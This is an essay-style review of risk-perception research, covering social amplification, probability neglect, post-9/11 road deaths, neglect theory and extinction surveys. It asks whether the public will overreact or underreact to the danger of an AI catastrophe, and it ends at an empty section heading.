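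An event can have this effect without hurting anybody. People may infer that managers are hiding the danger when officials resign for reasons of conscience, or that experts don't understand the danger when scientists argue about whether a study is valid. Experts disagree a lot about AI. The New Humanist essay reports that Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of the field, puts the chance that AI will wipe out humanity within 30 years at 10 per cent unless governments regulate it strongly. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, thought this less likely than an asteroid strike.

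Signal value is one part of a wider process that Kasperson and colleagues call the social amplification of risk. In the first of its two stages, information about an event passes through a series of "stations", such as scientists, government agencies, journalists, campaigners and friends. Each of them selects and reworks it before passing it on. Heavy coverage, public disputes, dramatic details and loaded images such as mushroom clouds tend to strengthen the message. In the second stage, people and institutions respond, for example by protesting, boycotting a product or changing the law. Others then react to those responses, so the effects spread outwards.

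The effects of an accident can reach people who had nothing to do with it. Switzerland once recalled 200 tons of Vacherin Mont d'Or cheese because of bacterial contamination and ordered it incinerated. French makers of the cheese were pleased at first, but worldwide consumption then fell by more than 25 per cent, which hurt their sales too. An accident with one company's AI might hurt its competitors in the same way. Precautions can also create danger. After Three Mile Island, operators around the world shut down and restarted their reactors more often for safety checks, although shutdown and restart are by far the riskiest stages of running a reactor.

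The same process can also reduce public concern about a danger. Kasperson and colleagues cite indoor radon, smoking and driving without a seat belt as serious risks that attracted little public interest. Concern was both amplified and reduced in the case of ethylene dibromide, which was used as a pesticide on soil and grain and also entered the air from leaded petrol. In 1984 the US Environmental Protection Agency knew that petrol was a significant source of exposure, but it concentrated on food and water because the public was already worried about contamination there. The public therefore heard about cancer risks from tainted food but not from the air.

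This flexibility limits what anyone can predict from the idea. The idea would fit a public that panicked about AI, one that was indifferent to it, or one that panicked about one use and ignored another. Kasperson and colleagues themselves called it a "fledgling conceptual framework" and left open whether a full theory could ever predict public responses to new risks.

In the 1970s people became alarmed about recombinant DNA, the technique of joining genetic material from different organisms. Leaders in the field had told the public about a remote risk of contamination by newly created organisms, and quickly regretted it, according to Slovic and colleagues. According to a 1978 account, people at first praised the scientists for acting responsibly, but then the debate became heated and the scariest scenarios got the most publicity. Many participants forgot that the dangers were hypothetical,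 and in the end people vilified the scientists who had raised the subject.

People tend to judge an event likely if it is easy to imagine or remember, a habit called availability. Slovic and colleagues argue that discussing a remote danger makes it easier to imagine, and so makes it seem more likely, whatever the evidence shows. Even reassurance may not help. Sunstein (2002), in *Probability Neglect*, cites studies in which people became more concerned about an unlikely risk after discussions made up mostly of trustworthy-sounding assurances that it was tiny.

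AI resembles the case of DNA research more than Three Mile Island, because many of the warnings about AI come from people who helped create it. Unlike the DNA researchers, some of them want more publicity. Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of modern AI, told New Humanist that public awareness is "one of the most important factors" in managing catastrophic risks from AI.

The DNA episode is weak evidence of overreaction, though. The account comes from one writer who sympathised with the scientists, and a hypothetical danger can still deserve precautions. The episode may be more useful as evidence about unfamiliarity. DNA technology stood out on the 1987 map for unknown risk rather than dread risk, so a hazard may not need to be among the most dreaded to cause alarm. For AI, the public's reaction to the incidents of 2026 is better evidence than either analogy.

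### Probability neglect

Sunstein expects people to overreact because of probability neglect. This means that when a possible outcome arouses strong emotions, people concentrate on how bad it is and think too little about how likely it is.

The clearest demonstration is an experiment by Rottenstreich and Hsee, which Sunstein describes. Participants imagined a study in which they risked either a $20 penalty or a short, painful but not dangerous electric shock, and said how much they would pay to avoid it. For the penalty, the median payment was $1 to avoid a 1 per cent chance and $18 to avoid a 99 per cent chance. The odds made far less difference to what people would pay to avoid the shock.

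Even the payments to avoid the penalty were not perfectly rational. A 1 per cent chance of losing $20 costs 20 cents on average, but participants offered five times that. Sunstein accepts that people handle small probabilities badly with or without emotion. In one study, people would pay about the same for insurance whether the risk was 1 in 100,000 or 1 in 10 million.

Vivid description seems to make people less sensitive to the probability of a harm. *The Five Neglects* (Berger, Brown and colleagues, 2010) summarises an experiment in which Sunstein and Zeckhauser asked law students what they would pay to remove a cancer risk from arsenic in drinking water. The risk was 1 in 100,000 for some students and 1 in 1,000,000 for others. Students were willing to pay more to remove the larger risk when the description was unemotional, but about the same for either risk when it was gruesome.

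Berger and colleagues believe the same thing happened on a national scale at Love Canal, a neighbourhood in Niagara Falls, New York, with homes and a school on top of a chemical waste site. In the 1970s the chemicals began seeping into houses and gardens. Alarmed residents and heavy news coverage turned this into a national issue, and the federal government then relocated the residents and spent huge sums on cleaning up toxic sites. There is no conclusive evidence that the waste caused lasting health problems, and Berger and colleagues argue that the money would have prevented more harm elsewhere. They may be right, but the government had to act before anyone knew how the residents' health would turn out.

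Few outcomes are as emotive as human extinction, so probability neglect predicts that people will react similarly to a 0.1 per cent chance of it and a 10 per cent chance. Two things complicate this prediction.

People who ignore probabilities can also ignore the danger altogether. Sunstein reports that people tend to sort situations into "safe" and "unsafe", and that small risks often don't register. When researchers told people that the chance of dying in a car accident was one in four million per trip, 90 per cent said that they would not wear a seat belt. In *Worst-Case Scenarios*, Sunstein recommends drawing attention to the worst outcome to get people to protect themselves, but he also warns that overreaction is as real a problem as underreaction.

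Participants in these experiments knew the odds, but nobody knows the odds of an AI catastrophe. Sunstein allows that when people can't assign a probability to an outcome, they might do well to concentrate on the worst case. He calls this an important qualification, and it could apply to the whole debate about superintelligence.

### Road deaths after 11 September 2001

In most experiments on probability neglect, participants answer questions about imaginary payments. The best-known evidence that fear changes behaviour and kills people is Gigerenzer's *Out of the Frying Pan into the Fire* (2006). Gigerenzer uses "dread risk" to mean an unlikely event that kills many people at once, which is narrower than the factor of the same name. He hypothesised that after one such event, the terrorist attacks of 11 September 2001, some Americans drove instead of flying and died on the road as a result.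 Driving 12 miles carries about the same risk of death as a nonstop flight from Boston to Los Angeles.

Americans flew less after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Airline passenger miles were 20 per cent lower in October 2001 than a year earlier, 17 per cent lower in November and 12 per cent lower in December. Americans also seem to have driven more. In the first eight months of 2001, road travel was 0.9 per cent higher than in the same months of 2000. For a year after the attacks the annual increase was about 3 per cent, and then it fell to 0.5 per cent. On rural interstate highways, where people do much of their long-distance driving, the increase rose from 1 to 5.2 per cent in the last three months of 2001.

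To estimate the deaths, Gigerenzer took the average number of fatal crashes for each month from 1996 to 2000 and added nine, because the months before the attacks had slightly more fatal crashes than average. From October 2001 to September 2002 there were 1,505 more fatal crashes than this baseline. With 1.06 deaths per fatal crash, that makes 1,595 extra deaths, about six times the 256 passengers who died on the four hijacked planes.

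*Terrorism, dread risk and bicycle accidents* (Ayton, Murray and Hampton, 2019) describes a challenge to the estimate. Su and colleagues pointed out in 2009 that American driving had grown by an average of 2.91 per cent a year since 1970, so an increase of 2.9 per cent after the attacks was normal. They found a significant rise in road deaths only in the Northeast, where the attacks took place. Driving had not increased significantly there, but police had issued more traffic citations related to alcohol and drugs. Su and colleagues concluded that stress had made people drive worse.

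Gaissmaier and Gigerenzer replied in 2012 with figures for each state. In the last months of 2001, monthly driving rose by 27.2 miles per inhabitant, compared with an average rise of 9.9 miles in the same months of the previous five years. Driving rose most in states where people had more highways and more cars, and the increase was only weakly related to distance from New York. Traffic deaths rose in the same states as driving. These figures are a good answer to the stress theory, but they stop at the end of 2001. Of the 1,505 extra crashes, 1,188 happened in the following nine months, and the argument that fear of flying caused those still depends on the original comparison. Gigerenzer called the total an estimate, since no such study can rule out every other explanation.

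The effect also depends on the country. After bombs on Madrid commuter trains killed about 200 people in 2004, Spaniards took fewer trains for two months, but they didn't drive more, and road deaths fell. Ayton and colleagues studied London after the bombings of July 2005, which killed 52 people. Over the following months, passengers made 7.1 per cent fewer underground journeys than expected, and cycling on main roads was 10.6 per cent higher. In the second half of the year there were 214 more cycling casualties (injuries and deaths) than predicted, while car casualties did not rise.

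In all three countries, people avoided the kind of transport that terrorists had attacked. Whether this caused further harm depended on what they used instead. Similarly, a patient who refuses an accurate AI diagnostic program might get a worse diagnosis. But applications that people can refuse, like this one, mostly do not fit the profile of a dreaded hazard. People cannot avoid a superintelligence by switching to an alternative, so those who feared one would have to act through governments and companies. The evidence on road deaths does not show how well that would work.

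### How much fear is too much

Other people have inferred from Slovic's research that the public overreacts, but Slovic does not conclude that the public is foolish. In *Perception of risk*, Slovic argued that lay people sometimes lack information but have a much richer idea of risk than experts do, because they include legitimate concerns that experts leave out. In Science News' *9/11's Fatal Road Toll*, Slovic called the road deaths a possible extreme example of relying on emotion to judge risk, a shortcut that often works well.

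Kasperson and colleagues denied that there is a "true" risk which society then distorts. They described the social amplification of risk as a corrective, because it draws attention to harms that technical assessments omit. They are partly right. If a reactor accident shows that a company can't run its plant safely, people have learned something important even if nobody dies. But if no estimate of risk is better than any other, nobody can overreact or underreact. Kasperson and colleagues don't really believe that all estimates are equally good, since they also warn that people underestimate radon and smoking.

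Sunstein rejects the idea that ordinary people have a rival rationality superior to that of experts. He thinks people who consider how bad an outcome is but not how likely it is are thinking less clearly than experts. But he grants that people sometimes rationally care about values that experts disregard.

These positions can be reconciled. Someone who objects to an automated hiring decision because it is unfair is not neglecting probability, and a low death toll does not address the objection. But paying the same to avoid a tiny chance of disaster as a large one is a mistake, even under a richer concept of risk. Concern about superintelligence can include both, since people may resent that a few companies are deciding for everybody and also have no clear idea how likely a disaster is.

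Experts can also be badly wrong about probabilities. Slovic and colleagues describe a test in which seven internationally known engineers estimated how high an embankment could be built before its clay foundation failed. Each gave a range that was supposed to have a 50 per cent chance of containing the right answer, but none of the ranges contained it. If their confidence had been justified and their errors independent, the chance of all seven missing would have been 1 in 128. Engineers did not usually calculate the odds of failure for new dams, even though about one dam in 300 failed when its reservoir was first filled.

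Those engineers could learn from existing embankments and dams, but forecasters of AI catastrophe have no past cases, and their estimates differ widely. Hilliard and colleagues cite a 0.38 per cent chance of human extinction from AI according to superforecasters, people with a strong record of predicting events, and 3 per cent according to AI experts. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, has given a 10 to 25 per cent chance that AI goes catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilisation, which is a broader category than extinction. Whether a public response looks like an overreaction could therefore depend on which estimate is used.

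### Writers who apply the argument to AI

Quillette's *Irrational AI-nxiety* (2017), an early example, describes very smart people's fears about AI as "a form of cognitive bias owed to our evolved psychology" and finds little cause for alarm "at the moment". It was published before today's chatbots existed. Its appeal to evolution also proves little, because a bias towards fear would exist whether or not AI was dangerous.

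Hilliard and colleagues make a fuller case. They write of "mass hysteria" about a robot doomsday, and cite as evidence the nearly 34,000 people who signed a 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. They blame unfamiliarity, gloomy news coverage, decades of films about killer machines, and the tendency to judge a risk by the feelings it arouses. Their main remedy is education. Two of the three authors work at Holistic AI, a London company.

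A petition with 34,000 signatures is too small to be good evidence of mass hysteria. Lack of education might explain why some members of the public fear AI, but it wouldn't show that they are wrong, and it is a strange explanation for a fear that Hinton and Bengio share.

Hilliard and colleagues also treat the forecasts of 0.38 and 3 per cent as showing that the threat is low. The philosopher Huw Price objects to this kind of reasoning in *Big bang, low bar*, an article about the public debate over AI and extinction. He argues that the more disastrous a failure would be, the more unlikely it has to be before we can safely ignore it. In a world of about eight billion people, a 0.38 per cent chance of extinction amounts to an average of 30 million deaths, and reducing that chance by a hundredth of a percentage point would save 800,000 lives on average. A precaution might still be a bad idea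 if it didn't work or if it held up medical research that would have saved more lives, but the low probability of extinction is not enough to rule it out.

Another complaint is that talk of extinction distracts people from harm AI is already doing. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested this, and the University of Zurich reports that people stayed aware of present threats even after reading apocalyptic warnings.

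The New Humanist essay warns more about what governments might do. It compares some campaigning about superintelligence to a moral panic, in which members of an elite turn their private fears into hasty laws that outlast the panic. It also cites Peter Thiel, a technology investor with stakes in several AI companies, who has warned that fear could lead to harmful overregulation. But most of this concerns a possible future panic. When the essay appeared, there had been little public protest about superintelligence. A California bill to reduce catastrophic risks from advanced AI had failed in 2024 after heavy lobbying by the industry, although four in five Americans supported it.

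## Why theories of neglect predict underreaction to AI catastrophe

Lawyers, psychologists, economists and writers on AI have argued that people and institutions pay too little attention to disasters that are rare and have never happened before. The prediction that people will underreact to the danger of an AI catastrophe comes from these arguments. "Neglect theory" is a handy name for them, though the explanations for the neglect differ and nobody has published a single theory that covers them all.

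Berger and colleagues, who blamed probability neglect for overspending after Love Canal, also describe the opposite mistake, which they call consequence neglect. When a risk is tiny and people have never experienced it, they notice that it is unlikely and ignore how bad it would be. One example is an asteroid impact like the one that may have wiped out the dinosaurs. They cite an annual chance between 1 in 50 million and 1 in 100 million, and think a cost-benefit analysis would probably favour spending more on prevention.

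If such an impact killed all eight billion people alive, the average toll would be 80 to 160 deaths a year, which is lower than the toll of many dangers that get little attention. The case for spending much more therefore depends on how much people value the generations who would never be born.

### The tragedy of the uncommons

The legal scholar Jonathan Wiener (2016), in *The tragedy of the uncommons*, starts from an older idea, the tragedy of the commons. When herders share a pasture, each gains by adding another animal, and together they ruin the grass. Societies can often solve such problems because they see the damage and learn from it to act together. Wiener argues that rare catastrophes ("uncommons" risks) are different, because nobody gets the experience that would teach them to cooperate. He names three reasons for neglect:

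- Unavailability is the lack of remembered examples, which makes an event seem less likely or less worth preparing for.
- Mass numbing is the failure of concern to grow in proportion to the number of people harmed.
- Underdeterrence means that the threat of punishment is too weak, because a big enough catastrophe would leave nobody to punish those responsible.

The public tends to worry more than experts do about vivid risks that people have experienced. Wiener expects the reverse for rare catastrophes, with experts worrying more than the public.

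Wiener also thinks the best reason for precaution is the inability to learn from experience, not uncertainty as such. Doctors are uncertain about the side effects of a new drug, but they can withdraw it after the first bad cases, whereas nobody could correct a mistake after human extinction. He warns, however, that a badly chosen precaution could create a catastrophic risk of its own.

### Learning from a small sample

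Suppose a disaster has a 1 per cent chance of happening each year, and a hundred people in different places each watch for 20 years. Each person's chance of seeing no disaster is 0.99 to the power of 20, or about 82 per cent. So about 82 of the hundred would never see one, and if they judged only by what they had seen, they would put the risk at zero.

About 17 people would see one disaster in 20 years and might conclude that the annual risk is 5 per cent, five times the true figure. One or two would see more than one disaster. The average of these estimates is correct, but most people are too relaxed and a few are much too worried. Psychologists call choices based on what people have seen for themselves "decisions from experience", to distinguish them from choices in which people are told the odds.

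This gives neglect theory a mechanism that doesn't require people to be stupid or emotional. It also predicts the sudden change that Berger and colleagues describe, from too little attention before the first disaster to too much just after it.

Extinction is a harder case because longer observation doesn't help. Anyone who looks back over human history will find no extinction of humanity, whether our ancestors were safe or merely lucky. The closest call may have come before writing existed. *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgement of global risks* (Yudkowsky, 2008) mentions the eruption of the Toba supervolcano around 73,000 BCE, which may have left only a few thousand people alive.

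Experience of small disasters can mislead people too. Yudkowsky, who has long warned that AI could destroy humanity, cites the geographer Robert Kates's 1962 study of people living on flood plains. Kates called them "prisoners of their experience" because they seemed to treat recent floods as the worst that could happen. Later research found that dams and levees made floods rarer but people less careful, and that the damage from each flood rose so much that average yearly damage went up.

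People who get used to AI errors that a company fixes within days may likewise assume that all AI failures will be that small. But the flood studies can't show whether people will make this assumption, because large and small floods are the same kind of event, while an AI catastrophe might not resemble a chatbot's mistakes at all.

### Flood insurance and seat belts

The best evidence that people neglect unlikely disasters comes from their decisions about protecting themselves. In *Behavioral Decision Theory Perspectives on Protective Behavior*, Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1985) review surveys and experiments that they and Howard Kunreuther, an economist who studied disasters, carried out with other researchers.

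The US government subsidised flood insurance heavily, but few people bought it. In laboratory experiments, people preferred to insure against likely, small losses and tended to refuse cover for unlikely, large ones. Standard economic theory predicts the reverse, since a cautious person gains most from insurance against ruin.

Most of the homeowners interviewed expected no federal aid after a disaster, and they seemed not to have thought about how they would recover. Slovic and colleagues suggest that people have "a finite reservoir of concern" and would find life impossible if they worried about every remote danger. People also seemed to think of insurance as an investment, which pays off more often when losses are common.

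Seat belts followed the same pattern. Despite advertising campaigns and warning buzzers, fewer than 20 per cent of American motorists wore them at the time. The chance of a fatal accident on any one trip was about 1 in 3.5 million. Over 50 years and about 40,000 trips, though, a driver had a 1 per cent chance of being killed and a 33 per cent chance of at least one disabling injury. In experiments, people viewed seat belts more favourably when they considered these lifetime figures.

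Likewise, a 1 per cent annual chance of a flood becomes a 22 per cent chance over 25 years. A 0.2 per cent annual chance of AI catastrophe sounds negligible, but if it stayed constant it would come to about 5 per cent over 25 years. People may therefore neglect these risks partly because they think about one year, or one trip, at a time.

This evidence applies less clearly to AI. People who declined flood insurance were saving their own money, and the researchers could calculate the odds. Protection from a superintelligence would have to come from governments and companies, and someone who won't pay an insurance premium might still vote for a levee.

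*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), a paper about insuring the most advanced AI, treats it as widely accepted that people buy too little cover against unlikely catastrophes. But it also describes an argument that worry makes people pay attention to smaller risks and buy more insurance. If people dread AI, they may not ignore its risks the way flood-plain residents ignored floods.

Professionals make similar mistakes. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) gives the example of the terrorist attacks of 11 September 2001, which exposed insurers to losses they had not priced properly. The market for terrorism insurance froze until a federal programme shared the risk. The paper warns insurers not to wait for AI losses before preparing for catastrophic ones.

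*High impact low probability events* (McMillan, Pescaroli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 109 papers, found that institutions tend to prioritise short-term risks over rare ones. One reason is that they commonly score a risk by combining its probability with its impact. A rare catastrophe can then get the same score as a frequent nuisance, although it could do far more harm and the estimate of its probability is much less reliable. The review also found that individuals often misjudge rare events, but they may either overestimate them or dismiss them entirely.

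### The same psychologists on both sides

The 1985 review also summarizes the psychometric paradigm. Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein therefore helped to found both the research that people use to predict overreaction to AI and the research they use to predict underreaction. Similarly, Richard Zeckhauser wrote about overreaction with Sunstein and about consequence neglect with Berger.

Slovic and colleagues noticed a difference in tone between the two halves of their work. They used insurance and seat belts to illustrate the limits of human judgment, but described lay people's views about risk as "strong, consistent and reasonable". They wanted to explain why people strongly oppose some hazards and ignore others, as when people who live below great dams take little notice of experts' warnings. The two predictions therefore come from the same body of research and could both be right.

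### How concern grows with the number of deaths

To illustrate mass numbing, suppose that concern grows as the square root of the number of deaths, and that one death produces one unit of concern.

| Deaths | Units of concern | Concern per death |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 100 | 10 | 0.1 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 0.01 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 0.001 |
| 8,000,000,000 | about 89,000 | about 0.00001 |

A disaster that kills a million times as many people causes only a thousand times as much concern. Concern still rises with every death, so this kind of numbing doesn't make people indifferent to extinction, but it does make them less concerned about a small chance of an enormous disaster than about a certain, smaller one with the same expected death toll. For example, a certain loss of 80 million lives and a 1 per cent chance of losing eight billion both have an expected toll of 80 million. If people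 multiply their concern by the probability, the certain loss gets about 8,900 units of concern and the 1 per cent chance gets about 890.

The square root is only an illustration, and Yudkowsky reviews several experiments in which the response was flatter. In one, the described risk from chlorinated drinking water rose 600-fold, from 0.004 to 2.43 deaths a year per thousand people, but the amount people would pay to avoid it only quadrupled, from $3.78 to $15.23. A square-root curve would have raised it about 25-fold. In another, people offered $78 to save 20,000 birds from oil and $88 to save 200,000. Slovic and other researchers found that concern for human lives seems to follow a roughly logarithmic scale, on which each tenfold increase in deaths adds the same amount of concern.

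Payments may exaggerate the effect because people have limited money. Someone who would pay $3.78 to avoid the smaller risk from water would have to pay more than $2,000 to avoid the larger one if payments rose in proportion to risk.

Quist's *Why Do We Ignore Existential Risks?* summarises *End Times* (2019), the journalist Bryan Walsh's book about threats to civilisation, including AI. Walsh suggests that concern can even shrink as the possible death toll grows, citing Slovic's finding that sympathy can start to fade when people see two needy victims instead of one. If so, the square-root curve overestimates concern about very large death tolls.

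But these experiments are mostly about strangers. An AI catastrophe that killed everyone would also kill the person answering the question and their children and friends. People can want to prevent such a catastrophe without feeling the deaths of eight billion strangers, so numbing better explains why people care too little about distant disasters than why they would ignore their own extinction.

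### When nobody is left to punish

Underdeterrence affects companies and officials more than the public. Courts normally discourage carelessness by making those who cause harm pay for it, but a company can't pay more than it owns. Suppose a company worth $100 billion runs a 1 per cent risk of causing $50 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $500 billion, but the most the company can expect to pay is $1 billion. If the accident killed everyone, the company would pay nothing.

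The legal scholar Gabriel Weil makes this point about AI, noting that a lawsuit is no use if "no one is alive to sue or be sued". An essay in the magazine Noema proposes punishing developers for creating the risk instead of waiting for the catastrophe. If a system caused a small harm that showed it could have caused a much larger one, its developer would have to pay for both the harm and the risk. Weil accepts that this could backfire, because companies might learn to prevent the small accidents without making the large one much less likely.

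Developers also have a reason to be careful even if no court would hold them liable, because they would die too. Yudkowsky observes that even reckless scientists need a world in which to pursue their goals, so anyone who destroys the Earth will probably do it by mistake. But a company that succeeds keeps much of the profit, while everyone shares the danger if it fails, so its owners could rationally accept a risk that the rest of the world would refuse.

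### Dismissing the unprecedented as absurd

People may also reject an idea before they consider how likely it is. In an essay of 2007, *Absurdity Heuristic, Absurdity Bias*, Yudkowsky describes a rule of thumb by which people judge an event unlikely if it doesn't resemble what usually happens. Eggs do not unscramble themselves, and it's sensible to doubt anyone who says that one did. He thinks the rule misleads people in three situations:

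- They know a law of nature that should override appearances. Most objects fall, for example, but physics predicts that a helium balloon will rise.
- They have abstract evidence, such as statistics, but reject it because the conclusion sounds wrong.
- They are judging a future so distant that resemblance to the present is a poor guide.

In 1913 American prosecutors accused the radio pioneer Lee de Forest of fraud, partly for saying that it would soon be possible to transmit the human voice across the Atlantic. They called his statements "absurd and deliberately misleading". Yudkowsky argues that people who have called predictions absurd over the past few centuries would have done better to say "I don't know".

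Readers of the essay objected that he had chosen his examples from predictions that came true and left out the many strange ones that failed. One quoted the astronomer Carl Sagan's remark that people laughed at Columbus and the Wright brothers, but also at Bozo the Clown. The objection is a good one, because sounding absurd is some evidence against a prediction. But as another reader pointed out, calling something absurd means giving it almost no chance, and anyone who does this often will sometimes be badly wrong. Strangeness alone therefore can't justify certainty that a prediction is false.

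Yudkowsky's own examples show how quickly what people find absurd can change. He listed "machines thinking" alongside an egg unscrambling and the dead coming back to life. Few people who use a chatbot would include it now. His argument may still apply to the idea of AI killing everyone, but it is weaker than it was in 2007.

In his 2008 chapter, Yudkowsky writes that very large disasters seem to put people into a different frame of mind. He describes people who would never hurt a child but respond to talk of extinction by wondering whether humanity deserves to survive. He thinks the phrase "end of the world" reminds them of myths, novels and films, where a sad ending is a matter of taste. He calls this observation anecdotal and says psychologists should study it.

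### The case for underreaction, and its weak points

Applied to AI, these arguments combine into a chain:

1. Nobody has experienced an AI catastrophe, so people lack the examples that would make it seem likely.
2. Many of those who hear about it dismiss it as absurd or as fiction.
3. Those who take it seriously don't become more concerned in proportion to the number of lives at risk.
4. Companies and officials who could prevent it do not expect to be around for any punishment.
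5. Society therefore does less to prevent it than the likely harm would justify.

One obvious objection to the claim that people lack examples is that films have shown AI turning on its makers for decades. Both imagined and remembered examples affect how people judge risk, and Slovic and colleagues warned in 1985 that "a vivid film could seriously bias risk judgments". *Dark Speculation* (2025), a paper on assessing the risks of advanced AI, considers a frightening story that seems fairly probable to a naive observer but whose probability, on closer analysis, is close to zero. It recommends having separate groups invent the stories and estimate their odds.

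Films could also contribute to neglect, since they usually end with somebody saving the world. A vivid story can also make people worry more about one version of a danger than about the danger as a whole. In an experiment Yudkowsky describes, business students about to travel to Bangkok said what they would pay for insurance against terrorism. On average, they offered $17.19 for cover on the flight home, $13.90 for both flights and $7.44 for the entire trip. Cover for the entire trip includes both flights, so it can't be worth less. Films about robot armies might likewise make people afraid of robot armies but not of less cinematic AI catastrophes.

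Nuclear war is a stronger counterexample. Nobody has ever fought a war in which both sides used nuclear weapons, yet the prospect of one drew huge protest movements during the Cold War, and nuclear weapons were an extreme case of dread risk on Slovic's 1987 map. But people had partial precedents in the photographs of Hiroshima and Nagasaki and the many test explosions. Campaigners on AI risk have no comparable disaster to point to. The comparison suggests that people can fear and organise against a catastrophe that has never happened, but may first need to see something real that resembles it.

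AI developers have also issued warnings, which the press has reported widely. Noema notes that the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed a 2023 statement that called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. Such warnings make it harder to dismiss the risk as a fantasy of outsiders.

But the developers kept building AI, and people often take their cue from how others behave. Yudkowsky cites experiments in which smoke entered a room from under a door. Of the participants who were alone, 75 per cent reported it. When a participant sat with two actors who calmly ignored the smoke, only 10 per cent did, even as the room filled with haze. Someone who hears a chief executive warn about extinction and then announce a new product may likewise conclude that there is no emergency.

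Even if all the psychology is right, it can't establish that society is doing too little about AI catastrophe, because that depends on how likely a catastrophe is and whether anyone can prevent it. Yudkowsky similarly warns against using psychology to win technical arguments, asking "what matters the psychology?" if someone has made no factual errors.

### What people think of human extinction

*The Psychology of Existential Risk* (Schubert, Caviola and Faber, 2019) was the first direct study of how bad ordinary people think extinction would be. Using a thought experiment by the philosopher Derek Parfit, participants compared three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80 per cent of the world's population, and one that kills everyone. Most ranked the last as the worst. Those who did then said whether the difference was greater between the first and second outcomes or between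 the second and third.

Someone who counts only the deaths will choose the difference between no catastrophe and 80 per cent of people dying, because it involves four times as many deaths. Someone who thinks mainly about the loss of humanity's future will choose the difference between 80 and 100 per cent, because humanity can recover from the smaller catastrophe. Schubert and colleagues describe people who give the second answer as finding extinction uniquely bad. They also tried four variations of the question. The table gives the share of people in each group who found extinction uniquely bad.

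| Version of the question | British public | US public |
|---|---|---|
| Basic version | 23% | 19% |
| The victims are zebras | 44% | 35% |
| People become sterile instead of dying | 47% | 29% |
| Reminder to consider the long-term consequences | 50% | 39% |
| Survival leads to a very long and happy future | 77% | 67% |

All the increases were statistically significant except the one for sterility in the United States. The zebra result suggests that people focus on the immediate victims when those victims are human. The reminder added only a few sentences, but it roughly doubled the share who found extinction uniquely bad. Many people had apparently not considered the long term before the reminder, but it may also have hinted at the answer the researchers wanted.

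Schubert and colleagues gave the basic version to 31 people who regarded reducing the risk of extinction and similar catastrophes as the most important cause. Of the 28 who ranked the outcomes as expected, 24 found extinction uniquely bad. This helps explain why such people and the general public can disagree about how important the same risk is.

It is weaker evidence that the public will underreact to AI. In a separate survey of 183 Americans, 78 per cent said extinction would be bad, and on average respondents felt strongly that humanity should prevent it. Preventing a catastrophe that would kill 80 per cent of humanity would already justify enormous effort, so people can support that effort without finding extinction uniquely bad. It also isn't clearly a mistake to care more about existing people than about people who might exist later.

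*Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, a follow-up by Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026), casts doubt on the idea that people treat unprecedented events as impossible. The median estimate of the chance of human extinction within about a century was 5 per cent in two American samples and 15 per cent in a Chinese one. About three-quarters of participants in each country put the chance at 1 per cent or more.

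When Americans ranked eight issues by importance, preventing extinction came sixth on average, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order. The median American respondent said extinction would have to be 30 per cent likely before preventing it became society's top priority, compared with 40 per cent for the median respondent in China.

Coleman and colleagues tried to change these priorities in two experiments. In one, participants first considered a threat to a city of a million people, which made the stakes of extinction look larger. The probability of extinction they required before making it the top priority fell from 20 to 9.5 per cent, but they did not give extinction any more priority over other issues. In the other, participants spent 10 to 15 minutes learning to multiply the probability of an outcome by its value. Their priorities did not change either,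 and their median estimate of the chance of extinction was 5 per cent, compared with 12 per cent among people without the training.

These results fit neglect theory, but people's answers also varied a lot with the question. In the first American survey, 63 per cent agreed that reducing the risk of extinction should be society's very highest priority, yet 71 per cent gave estimates below their own threshold for making it so, which means at least a third did both. When participants weighed extinction against other issues one at a time, they leaned slightly towards preventing extinction in the city experiment and slightly towards the other issues in the training experiment. People don't seem to have settled views about the priority of extinction, so it is hard to say how much they neglect it.

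People may also fail to act for a simpler reason, which is that they overestimate current spending on reducing the risk of extinction. The median American participant in the survey thought the world already spent 2 per cent of its income on this and should spend 11 per cent. Two per cent would be about two trillion dollars a year, which is almost certainly far more than the world spends. People who believe that governments already spend so much have less reason to protest, even if the true figure would alarm them. None of Wiener's three mechanisms covers this mistake.

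## Where the two predictions conflict, and what would decide between them

Someone who hates automated hiring but never thinks about superintelligence fits both predictions. The predictions conflict only when they concern the same harm, the same kind of response and the same period.

Neglect theory is about rare catastrophes, so it predicts nothing about chatbots or hiring software. The psychometric paradigm applies to any hazard that people can rate. The theories therefore make competing predictions only about AI catastrophe.

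Different groups can also respond to the same hazard in opposite ways. The public sees more risk in nuclear waste than most radiation experts do. But Kunreuther's *Commentary on Terrorism and Risk Communication* (2009) reports that property owners in places that might get a nuclear waste facility tend to dismiss the risk as negligible.

### Four kinds of response

People can respond emotionally to the danger of an AI catastrophe, estimate its probability, rank it among their priorities, or act on it, for example by voting, protesting or refusing to use a product. Overreaction means something different in each case.

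| Response | Overreaction | Underreaction |
|---|---|---|
| Feeling | dread that harms the person or drives out more urgent worries | too little worry to hold anyone's attention |
| Estimated probability | well above the best estimates | well below the best estimates |
| Rank | above problems likely to do more harm | below problems likely to do less harm |
| Action | precautions that cost more than the harm they prevent | no precautions, even where they would be worth the cost |

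The paradigm's usual measure, perceived risk, mixes feeling with estimated probability. The flood insurance and seat belt studies behind neglect theory measured what people did. A homeowner who rates floods as terrifying but has no flood insurance would therefore be evidence for both theories.

Weber (2006), in *Experience-Based and Description-Based Perceptions of Long-Term Risk*, gives examples of these responses diverging. In one experiment, farmers in Argentina rated their worry about politics, the weather, and the prices of supplies and crops. When they got a forecast of bad weather, they worried more about the climate but less about politics, although nothing political had changed. Weber, the psychologist who later reran the Oregon study with Fox-Glassman, describes this as a finite pool of worry. If worry is limited, a war or a recession could make AI a lower priority without anyone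 thinking it had become safer.

Strong feelings can also lead to little action. American farmers who worried about global warming in the early 1990s tended to do one thing about it, such as irrigating, protecting themselves against price changes or lobbying the government, and hardly ever did two. Weber thinks the first step relieves the worry, whether or not it was the most useful one. People who sign a petition about AI might stop there for the same reason.

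### Before and after the first accident

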